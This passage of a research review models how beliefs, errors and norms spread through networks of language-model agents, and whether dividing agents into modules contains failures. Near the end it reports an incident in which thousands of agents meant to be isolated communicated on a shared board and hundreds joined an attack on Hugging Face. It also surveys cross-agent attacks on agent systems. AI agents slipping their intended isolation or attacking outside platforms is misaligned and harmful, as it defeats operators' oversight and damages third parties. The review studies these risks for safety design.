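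A fully connected network never reached unanimity either, for a different reason. About 81 per cent of the neighbours of each agent answering no disagreed with it, but on this question agents switched from no to yes only when at least 85 per cent disagreed. On a sparser network, some agents will by chance have more than 85 per cent of their neighbours disagreeing, so they can switch first.

### A consensus that outlasts its causes

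Most threshold models assume that active nodes stay active. Banerjee and Moghaddas tested this by asking agents that already held a belief whether to keep or abandon it, given the number of peers who still accepted it. They then raised the share of permanent believers in a network from zero to 40 per cent and lowered it again.

As the share of permanent believers increased, a claim spread only once that share was substantial. When the share was then reduced, everyone kept believing the claim, even after no permanent believers remained. The area between the rising and falling paths was 0.067 for a plausible claim and 0.252 for an implausible one. Over a range of 0.4, these areas equal average gaps of 17 and 63 percentage points in the share of believers. The gap was larger for the implausible claim because it was much harder to establish, while agents surrounded by believers kept either claim.

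Banerjee and Moghaddas conclude that a consensus is far harder to remove than to establish. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because it withdrew the support for a belief without adding any opposition. Once all the agents believed a claim, each agent's prompt still listed all ten peers as accepting it. The experiment did not measure how many committed disbelievers it would take to break such a consensus.

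### Neither a fraction nor a number

The prompts in these two studies could not show whether agents respond to the fraction or the number of active neighbours, because Banerjee and Moghaddas always described ten peers, even to an agent with six neighbours. If one of the six believed the claim, the prompt reported about two out of ten. They therefore assumed in their networks that agents respond to the fraction.

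Baumann and Starnini (2026) tested this assumption in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*. They instructed a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to act as a social media user who wants to maximise engagement. They showed it a political post, told it that m of the k accounts it follows supported the post, and asked whether to share it. For each of four posts, they ran every combination of m and k 200 times, using 147 values of k up to 155, which took about two million queries per post.

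An agent that saw two sharers among ten accounts shared with a probability of at most 0.01. With 20 sharers among 100, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. A pure fraction rule would give the same probability in both cases. A pure count rule fails as well, because the number of sharers at which an agent becomes more likely than not to share rises with the number of accounts it follows:

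| Accounts followed | Fraction needed | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.28–0.34 | about 6–7 |
| 50 | 0.18–0.29 | about 9–15 |
| 152 | 0.08–0.12 | about 12–18 |

The ranges cover the four posts. As the number of accounts rises from 20 to 152, the number needed to activate an agent roughly doubles or triples, whereas under a fraction rule it would grow more than sevenfold. Well-connected agents are therefore harder to activate than under a count rule but easier than under a fraction rule. Baumann and Starnini relate this to *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), which found that language-model agents follow a majority less strongly as the group grows.

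### From single decisions to cascades

Baumann and Starnini used these measurements to predict cascades. Let f(m,k) be the probability that an agent shares in a single decision. In their simulations, an agent decides again each time another of its contacts shares, so by the time m contacts have shared it has had m chances. It is inactive only if it declined every time, which gives

F(m,k) = 1 − [1 − f(1,k)] × [1 − f(2,k)] × … × [1 − f(m,k)].

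If f always equals p, this is 1 − (1 − p)^m, the response function of bond percolation. Repeated chances alone therefore produce a simple contagion, and complex contagion requires f to rise with m.

F never falls as m grows, even though f fell slightly for agents with many contacts. The process is also equivalent to one in which each agent draws a fixed threshold at the start. The tree-based equations for threshold cascades therefore apply unchanged.

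Baumann and Starnini compared these predictions with full simulations of 1,000 agents, each of which queried the language model for every decision. They used random networks with a mean degree of 2 or 5 and a network with hubs and a mean degree of about 6. The table gives f(1,3), the probability that an agent following three accounts shares after one of them has, and the seed fraction at which the predicted cascade reaches half of the agents:

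| Post | f(1,3) | Mean degree 2 | Mean degree 5 | With hubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to own a gun | 0.82 | 0.016 | 0.058 | 0.044 |
| Limit migration | 0.20 | 0.214 | 0.102 | 0.061 |
| Defund the police | 0.23 | 0.187 | 0.135 | 0.099 |
| Stop migration | 0.02 | above 0.30 | 0.211 | 0.133 |

In the full simulations, this seed fraction ranged from 0.059 to 0.206 across the four posts at mean degree 5, almost exactly as predicted. In networks with hubs, it ranged from 0.056 to 0.147, slightly above the predictions. Baumann and Starnini attribute such differences to the limited size of the networks.

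They also note that this agreement is expected, because their agents have no memory and see only the post, m and k. The formula would fail if agents remembered their earlier decisions. An agent with a 20 per cent chance of sharing at each of five independent decisions has a 67 per cent chance of sharing at least once. If it remembered its first refusal and stuck to it, its chance would stay at 20 per cent. Even without memory, the post about the police spread slightly earlier than its measured response predicted.

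### Why ignoring degree fails

A simpler approach is to average the response curves for all the degrees in a network and give every agent the resulting curve. This fails badly on the network with hubs. Agents with ten or more contacts are 11 per cent of its population, but they account for 94 per cent of the average because they have many different degrees. The average therefore resembles the response of a hub, which needs only a small fraction of its contacts to share. It predicts that a seed fraction of 0.01 or less is enough for any of the posts, whereas the measured responses require 0.04 to 0.13.

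The averaged curve can also underestimate how likely an agent is to share. For the post about guns, it puts the probability at 0.45 instead of 0.82 for an agent with one sharer among three contacts, so it does not predict the global cascade at mean degree 2.

Weighting each degree by the number of agents who have it reduces the average error in predicted final cascade size from 14 to 9 percentage points across posts and networks, but makes some predictions worse. The error disappears if every agent has the same degree.

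A response measured in one large group does no better. Baumann and Starnini gave every agent the response of an agent with 155 contacts. Every post spread through every network from a seed fraction of 0.005 when they applied this response to the fraction of contacts who had shared the post, but the posts hardly spread when they applied it to the number who had.

This matters for Banerjee and Moghaddas's simulations, which apply a response measured with ten peers to agents with about six neighbours. Ten and six are much closer than 155 and three, so clustering may well still have an advantage after a correction, but the cascade sizes could change.

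### Simple and complex spread on the same network

On the same network, one post can spread globally while another dies out, because f(1,3) differs between posts. Suppose every agent follows three accounts in a network without short loops. Each newly active agent then activates 2 × f(1,3) others on average. For the post about guns this is 1.64, and a single random seed would start a global cascade about 99 per cent of the time. For the other three posts it is at most 0.46, so a cascade from one seed would die out.

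The post about guns spreads much like a simple contagion here, because the first sharer raises the probability of activation by 0.82 and the second can add at most 0.18.

For the post about limiting migration, the second sharer contributes far more than the first. Baumann and Starnini report that agents with three to five contacts become more likely than not to share it once a fraction between 0.37 and 0.46 of those contacts have shared it, based on linear interpolation between the measured points. For this to hold for an agent with three contacts and f(1,3) = 0.20, f(2,3) must be at least about 0.95. The second sharer then adds at least 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 to F, nearly four times as much as the first.

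Baumann and Starnini did not test whether the difference between the posts would persist if the wording changed. The difference also shrinks as agents follow more accounts. When agents follow 20 accounts, the thresholds for all four posts are between 28 and 34 per cent.

### Which measurements decide whether triangles help

The triangle criterion of Hackett and colleagues depends on what a second active neighbour adds, F2 − F1. For agents that decide once per sharer, F1 = f(1,z) and F2 − F1 = [1 − f(1,z)] × f(2,z). At the border where F1 = 1/(z − 1), triangles therefore help if

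f(2,z) > (z − 1)/(z − 2)².

With five neighbours, the border is at f(1,5) = 0.25, and triangles help there only if f(2,5) exceeds 0.44. With ten neighbours, the two values are 0.11 and 0.14. So for triangles to help at the border, an agent with five neighbours must be about 1.8 times as likely to share at its second decision as at its first, while an agent with ten must be about 1.3 times as likely. With three neighbours, triangles don't help for any post.

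Neither study measured responses across many degrees in clustered networks. Baumann and Starnini measured f(1,k) and f(2,k) for many degrees but used networks with few triangles, and Banerjee and Moghaddas used clustered networks but measured the response only for ten peers.

### When agents give reasons

The agents in these studies saw only how many peers agreed. Agents that work together usually see what the others wrote as well, and then one peer can be enough to change an agent's answer. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the answer and explanation of a single peer that disagreed with it. They tested seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters on tasks such as detecting sarcasm. Their influence score runs from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a complete change of answer) and was above 0.5 for most pairs of models.

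The agents started with an opposing answer instead of none, so this score is not the same as F1. But a single seed can start a global cascade among agents with five neighbours even when F1 is only 0.25, so these exchanges could well spread as a simple contagion. The result depended more on the receiving model than on the sending model, and larger models were not reliably harder to persuade. In 7 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the task, the agent became more certain of its original answer. Threshold models exclude this because they assume that another active neighbour never makes activation less likely.

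*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that every frontier model it tested also conformed, mainly when the peers' answer was close to the model's own. Ten peers often had no more effect than five. If all the peers gave the same answer, as in Solomon Asch's experiments, the fraction of peers giving that answer was 1 in both cases, so the result fits a rule based on that fraction better than one based on the number of peers.

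When agents exchange reasons, it also matters which neighbours are active. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, ran about 10,000 groups of agents, typically 32 in each, that exchanged short written arguments over eight rounds. On mathematics problems, agents with the correct answer had more influence than those with a wrong one, and wrong majorities switched to the correct answer more often than correct majorities switched to a wrong one. A response function that depends only on m and k would treat a correct answer and a wrong one the same if equal numbers of neighbours held them.

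## Would dividing AI agents into modules contain failures?

Someone who runs many AI agents could divide them into modules that have few links to each other, to keep a failure in one module from reaching the rest. How well this works depends on how the failure spreads. Some failures appear in every module without spreading at all.

### Four kinds of failure

A single faulty message can be enough to pass an error from one agent to the next. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000. The purchasing agent then orders materials for the larger number, the planning agent reorganises the factory around the order, and the logistics agent books a fleet of trucks.

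In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of spread in six software frameworks for teams of language-model agents. They gave one agent a plausible but outdated notice about a data source. In five of the frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in some teams that had a reviewer. Xie and colleagues modeled the spread as a simple contagion. The fitted chance that an agent with the error passed it to a given reader in one round was between 0.37 and 0.92, depending on who read whom, and agents almost never recovered.

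At these rates, a bridge between two modules would delay the error by less than three rounds on average. Even at 0.37 per round, the error has a 90 per cent chance of crossing within five rounds (1 − 0.63⁵). Modules therefore only delay such a message, unless there are no bridges or something filters what crosses them. The delay still has some value. In one workflow, a correction at step 2 came after one round of work based on the error, and a correction at step 6 came after nearly four. However, both formulas that Xie and colleagues fitted assume simple contagion, so the good fit does not rule out some reinforcement.

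Other errors do need reinforcement to spread. In what Reid and colleagues call conformity bias, agents repeat a claim because others have accepted it, and each new supporter adds to the pressure on the rest. The same process can establish a norm, such as a habit of skipping a check. Modules can either contain failures that need reinforcement or help them spread.

Overload works differently because an agent that cannot keep up may pass its tasks to others. In the sandpile model, links to another network took load off an overloaded network, up to a point. If overload among agents works similarly, isolating a module protects the others but makes large failures inside it more likely. None of the agent experiments described below measured load.

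A fault shared by all copies of a model can appear in every module without spreading between them. In another example from Reid and colleagues, five agents, all variants of one base model, check transactions for fraud. When criminals find a pattern that the model misreads, all five agents miss the fraud, and their agreement looks like confirmation that the transactions are legitimate.

Suppose three modules check every transaction and each misses 5 per cent of frauds. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss one fraud in 8,000. If they all miss the same frauds, that rises to one in 20, whether or not the modules communicate. Using different models in different modules reduces this risk, but Reid and colleagues warn that models from different families often have similar designs and overlapping training data.

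### When partial division is worse than none

The main example of the two-community model shows what can go wrong when errors need reinforcement to spread. Each agent reads about 20 others and adopts an error once 40 per cent of them have adopted it. At the start, 17 per cent of the population has the error, all in one half. As the operator replaces bridges with links inside the modules, μ falls from 1/2 towards zero.

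The error reaches every agent when μ is between 0.208 and 0.30, so an operator who stops dividing at μ = 0.25 turns a failure that would have died out into one that reaches every agent. Even the strictest division leaves nearly three times as many agents in error as no division.

The outcome changes with the number of agents that start with the error. The same equations give these final shares:

| Agents that start with the error | No division (μ = 0.50) | Partial division (μ = 0.25) | Strong division (μ = 0.10) |
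|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 13% | 14% | 50% |
| 17% | 18% | 100% | 50% |
| 25% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Strong division into modules helps contain an error only when a quarter of the population starts with it. When fewer start with it, division lets some outbreaks grow because it removes the outside contacts that would have kept the error from building up.

The dangerous middle range depends on several conditions:

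- The agents that start with the error are concentrated in one module and make up a sizeable share of it.
- The error needs reinforcement, and agents rarely drop it once they have adopted it.
- Each bridge that the operator removes makes room for an internal link, or agents respond to the fraction of their contacts in error, so that even a plain cut can enlarge a cascade.

Populations of agents could easily meet the first and third conditions. Agents in one module often work from the same documents, so a faulty document would cause many of them to make errors at once. And if an agent can read only a limited number of messages, dropping a message from another module leaves room for one from its own module.

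The second condition is less certain. Agents that saw only how many peers agreed responded roughly as threshold models assume, but agents that also saw a peer's reasons often changed their answer after one message. If one message is usually enough to change an agent's answer, no intermediate level of division is especially dangerous, but dividing the population also gives little protection.

An operator cannot assume that 0.208 is the limit for a real system. Nematzadeh and colleagues found that the value of μ at which a global cascade needs the fewest seeds rises with the mean degree. In a very dense network, almost every agent's share of active contacts is close to the average, so a fully active module activates the other only when μ reaches the threshold, here 0.4. Peng and colleagues found that cascades often spread fastest at an intermediate modularity, so partial division can also leave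 less time to respond.

Unlike people who study social networks, operators can decide exactly which agents read which others, so they can cap each agent's outside contacts. By Morris's condition, this protects a module better than a low average number of outside contacts does. But the guarantee assumes that agents adopt an error only above a sharp threshold. Their measured responses are gradual, so a few would adopt it even below the cap.

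### An experiment with two modules

*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) directly compares a modular network of agents with other networks. Ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, played six games of 20 rounds each. After every round, each agent received an anonymous summary of the group's result. It could also see the past actions of the agents it was linked to.

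Each of the four networks had 40 one-way links. The first had a few hubs, the second had the same number of links for every agent, and the third was well mixed. The fourth had two modules joined by a single bridge. The 40 one-way links form 20 two-way links, and the bridge is one of these, so μ is 0.05.

In three of the games, what pays for one agent harms the group. In the public-goods game, a token that an agent contributes returns half a token to that agent and five to the group as a whole. In the congestion game, a bar is worth visiting only if fewer than seven of the ten agents go. In the threshold game, contributions pay nothing until their total reaches a hidden level. Ilami and Heydari ran each combination of game and network 12 times and measured welfare, the group's total payoff with later rounds counting slightly less. The last column comes from their separate runs without any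 links:

| Game | Hubs | Equal links | Well mixed | Two modules | No links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 8,870 | 8,761 | 8,032 | 6,189 | 9,299 |
| Congestion | 163 | 124 | 151 | 110 | 192 |
| Threshold | 3,567 | 3,135 | 3,425 | 3,110 | 3,628 |

The two-module network had the lowest welfare of the four networks in all three games, 13 to 33 per cent below the best. In the other three games, where copying others tends to help the group, the choice of network made no clear difference or changed welfare by less than 2 per cent.

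Ilami and Heydari attribute the loss to local entrenchment, in which agents quickly copy harmful behaviour from others in their module and a single bridge brings in too little outside influence to correct them. This is the reverse of a well-known result about human cooperation, in which tight clusters protect cooperators from people who exploit them. That result assumes that successful strategies replace unsuccessful ones. The agents in these games mostly adjusted to what they saw, so members of each module reinforced whatever they were already doing.

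In all six games, an agent's next move depended on the earlier moves of the peers it could see, even after accounting for any trend in the rest of the group. In the congestion game, agents avoided their peers' choices, so poor coordination spread rather than a copied action.

But every agent on every network received the anonymous summary, which weakens the explanation. In the public-goods game, for example, both modules learned the total contribution after each round, so the bridge was not their only source of information about the rest of the group.

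The two-module network had the highest modularity, the most clustering and the slowest mixing, and it had no hubs. Because these properties occurred together, Ilami and Heydari do not attribute the loss to any one of them.

The two-module network did worse than the equal-links network, which also had no hubs, by 29 per cent in the public-goods game, 11 per cent in the congestion game and less than 1 per cent in the threshold game. Only the public-goods difference is large compared with the variation between runs. In the other two games, the lack of hubs may account for most of the gap between the two-module network and the best-performing network.

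In these three games, agents did better in complete isolation, where they could not see each other's bad examples and copy them, than in any of the four networks. But in a game where one agent's discovery could help everyone, letting every agent observe all the others raised welfare by 11 per cent compared with isolation. The benefit of isolation therefore depends on whether the behaviour that would spread is harmful, which an operator may not know in advance.

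All of these results come from one small model in groups of ten. The experiment also did not compare networks across a range of μ values, so it does not test whether an intermediate level of modularity is the most dangerous.

### Hubs, supervisors and agents on bridges

Some agents can do far more damage than others because of their position. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) examines how many committed agents it takes to overturn an established convention. In its simulations, pairs of neighbours each choose one of two words and do better if the words match. The agents choose words using response probabilities that earlier researchers extracted from four language models.

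All 10,000 agents began with a memory of agreeing on one word, except for a committed minority that always used the other. Passaro and colleagues looked for the smallest minority that changed the convention in at least half of the runs. These are the median results across models and pairs of words:

| Where the committed agents are | Very unequal degrees | Nearly equal degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 3% | 6% |
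| Random nodes | 16% | 13% |
| Low-degree nodes | 35% | 15% |

The medians in the first column differ widely, but they correspond to almost the same share of conversations. The best-connected 2.5 per cent of agents have about 55 neighbours each, compared with an average of 8.6, so they account for 2.5 × 55/8.6 ≈ 16 per cent of all link ends. A random 16 per cent of agents account for about the same share. The least-connected 35 per cent have only four or five neighbours each and account for between 16 and 17 per cent.

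Each step of the simulation picks a link at random, so an agent's share of link ends is also its share of conversations. Hubs seem to be powerful here mainly because they talk more. The match is only approximate, because in some cases fewer than 33 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough to change the convention, and in a few it changed only when every agent was committed.

Passaro and colleagues did not test a modular network, so applying their result to bridges is an inference. An agent on a bridge may have few links in total and still supply much of what one module reads. Suppose each of 50 agents in a module reads 16 colleagues and the same four coordinators, who relay everything from outside. The coordinators then supply 20 per cent of what every member reads, which is more than the 16 per cent that was typically enough in the simulations. To find the agents that could overturn a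 module's conventions, an operator should measure each agent's share of the messages the module receives, not its number of links in the whole network.

Making a network sparser can also make a useful convention easier to overturn. Among agents based on Phi-4, overturning the preferred word typically took a randomly placed minority of 29 per cent when everyone could talk to everyone, but only 13 per cent when each agent had four neighbours. Agents based on Llama 3.1 showed the opposite effect, with the minority needed rising from 24 to 31 per cent in the sparser network. An operator who cuts links to keep bad norms out would therefore need to test how this affects good norms with the model they are using.

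The experiments of Xie and colleagues come closer to showing how far an error can spread from an agent on a bridge between modules. In two of their frameworks, a supervisor exchanges messages with several workers, who have no links to each other. This is an extreme form of division, in which each worker is a module of one and the supervisor is at one end of every link. An error that entered at the supervisor reached all agents, while one that entered at a worker reached 9.7 per cent of agents in one framework and 15.9 per cent in the other.

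A supervisor in this position can block most errors from its workers, but nothing prevents its own errors from reaching them. An independent check on what the supervisor sends out would therefore protect more agents than a check on any one worker. The same should hold for an agent that links two larger modules, although the effect would be smaller if there are other links between them.

### Links for accuracy and links for spread

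Removing links between agents can limit the spread of failures, but it can also make the agents' answers less reliable. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) include both effects in one calculation in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*. In their example, each of 32 agents has its own answer, which is correct with probability 0.65, and takes a majority vote over that answer and those of its neighbours. To be right 90 per cent of the time, an agent needs 17 answers, its own and those of 16 neighbours.

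The same links carry errors. An agent in error exposes each neighbour an average of 0.12 times before someone corrects it, and each exposure leads to adoption with probability q. If every agent has k neighbours, each error produces 0.12qk new ones at first, and it dies out only if this number is below one. The range of safe networks then depends on q:

| Chance that an exposed agent adopts the error (q) | Neighbours needed for accuracy | Neighbours allowed by the limit on spread |
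|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | At least 16 | Any number up to 31 |
| 1/3 | At least 16 | At most 24 |
| 2/3 | At least 16 | At most 12 |

In the last row, no network is both accurate and safe. The operator would have to make agents more sceptical, correct errors sooner or accept lower accuracy. Accepting lower accuracy can be worthwhile, because the last few links improve it little. Reducing each agent's neighbours from 16 to 8 lowers accuracy from 90 to 83 per cent but halves the number of new errors that each error causes.

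This is a model of simple contagion that does not include modules. If every agent has k neighbours, an error initially produces 0.12qk new ones, whether the links stay inside modules or run between them. Replacing bridges with internal links therefore leaves this number unchanged. Removing bridges without replacing them lowers it, but also gives each agent fewer opinions to compare.

Extra links are also not always dangerous. If each agent divides a fixed amount of communication among its readers, doubling its readers halves each one's exposure. Niu and colleagues prove that the condition for an error to start multiplying then does not depend on the number of links. The network can still affect how far a cascade spreads.

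The accuracy calculation assumes that agents make independent mistakes, but copies of one model tend to make the same ones. In the extreme case, where all copies are right or wrong together, accuracy stays at 65 per cent however many neighbours an agent consults, and the links only spread errors. A shared model therefore narrows the range of useful networks and can eliminate it.

Niu and colleagues also ran an experiment with six agents based on Grok 4.3. One agent started with a false claim, and the average number of neighbours that accepted the claim from it was 0.67 when it had 2 neighbours, 1.33 when it had 4, and 1.67 when it had 5. A third of the exposed agents accepted the claim in every network.

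That third follows from the design, because the false claim carried a stated reliability of 0.80 and two of the six agents had private information with a lower stated reliability. The agents followed these ratings in all 420 decisions. The experiment therefore confirms that more links expose more agents, but it doesn't show how readily agents believe an error when nobody tells them how reliable it is.

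Dividing agents into modules also loses information when the modules report to a lead agent. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) estimates, from records of deployed research agents and multi-agent teams, that each extra layer of agents keeps about 54 per cent of the findings that would otherwise have reached the lead. The rest are lost because summaries leave things out and some agents misunderstand their instructions.

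In return, the lead reads less and has fewer chances to pick up an error that stays with it for the rest of the task. With 100 findings, it reads 10 summaries instead of all 100. But He's model assumes that an error in a subordinate's working memory disappears with that agent. In the chain-like workflows that Xie and colleagues studied, each agent passed errors to the next in its output, so the protection is probably smaller than the model predicts.

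### Isolation as a principle, and its failure in practice

Isolation can also mean restricting what a message can do, rather than who receives it. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, a survey of attacks and defences. They distinguish five boundaries, between an agent and its users, its tools, its actions, other agents, and the outside environment. They argue that many attacks that look unrelated all occur because material from a source with little authority gains more authority than it should have. Between agents, this happens when one agent treats another's message as an instruction rather than a contribution to check.

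Jing and colleagues want the system itself to enforce these boundaries, because an agent may ignore a prompt that tells it to be careful. Each message should include a record of where it came from, each agent should have only the powers its task requires, and operators should be able to trace how a failure spread and repair any shared memory it reached.

In a cascade model, such measures keep the link but lower the chance that one message activates an agent (F1). They help most against infectious messages, which would otherwise get through over even a single bridge. They help less against a plausible mistake that spreads by agreement, because an agent that reports a wrong figure and a colleague that believes it are both acting within their roles.

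The case rests mainly on the pattern the survey finds among known attacks, not on a comparison of isolated and connected populations. Jing and colleagues say that researchers have studied isolation between agents less systematically than attacks through users or the environment. They also call for tests that follow a failure across several boundaries, since many existing tests cover only one.

Isolating agents can contain failures only if the isolation holds in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation and meant to keep them fully isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on a shared message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700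 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The planned network had no links between these agents, but the board put each participant in reach of hundreds of others. A calculation based on the plan would have ruled out any cascade from one agent to another, so operators need to monitor the communication that actually takes place.

A fairly small number of unplanned contacts between modules could defeat the division. In the two-community model, suppose that each agent starts with 20 links inside its module and none outside. Once agents have acquired an average of about six contacts in the other module, a fully active module can activate the other. Six of 26 contacts is 23 per cent, just above the limit of about 22 per cent for a network of that density.
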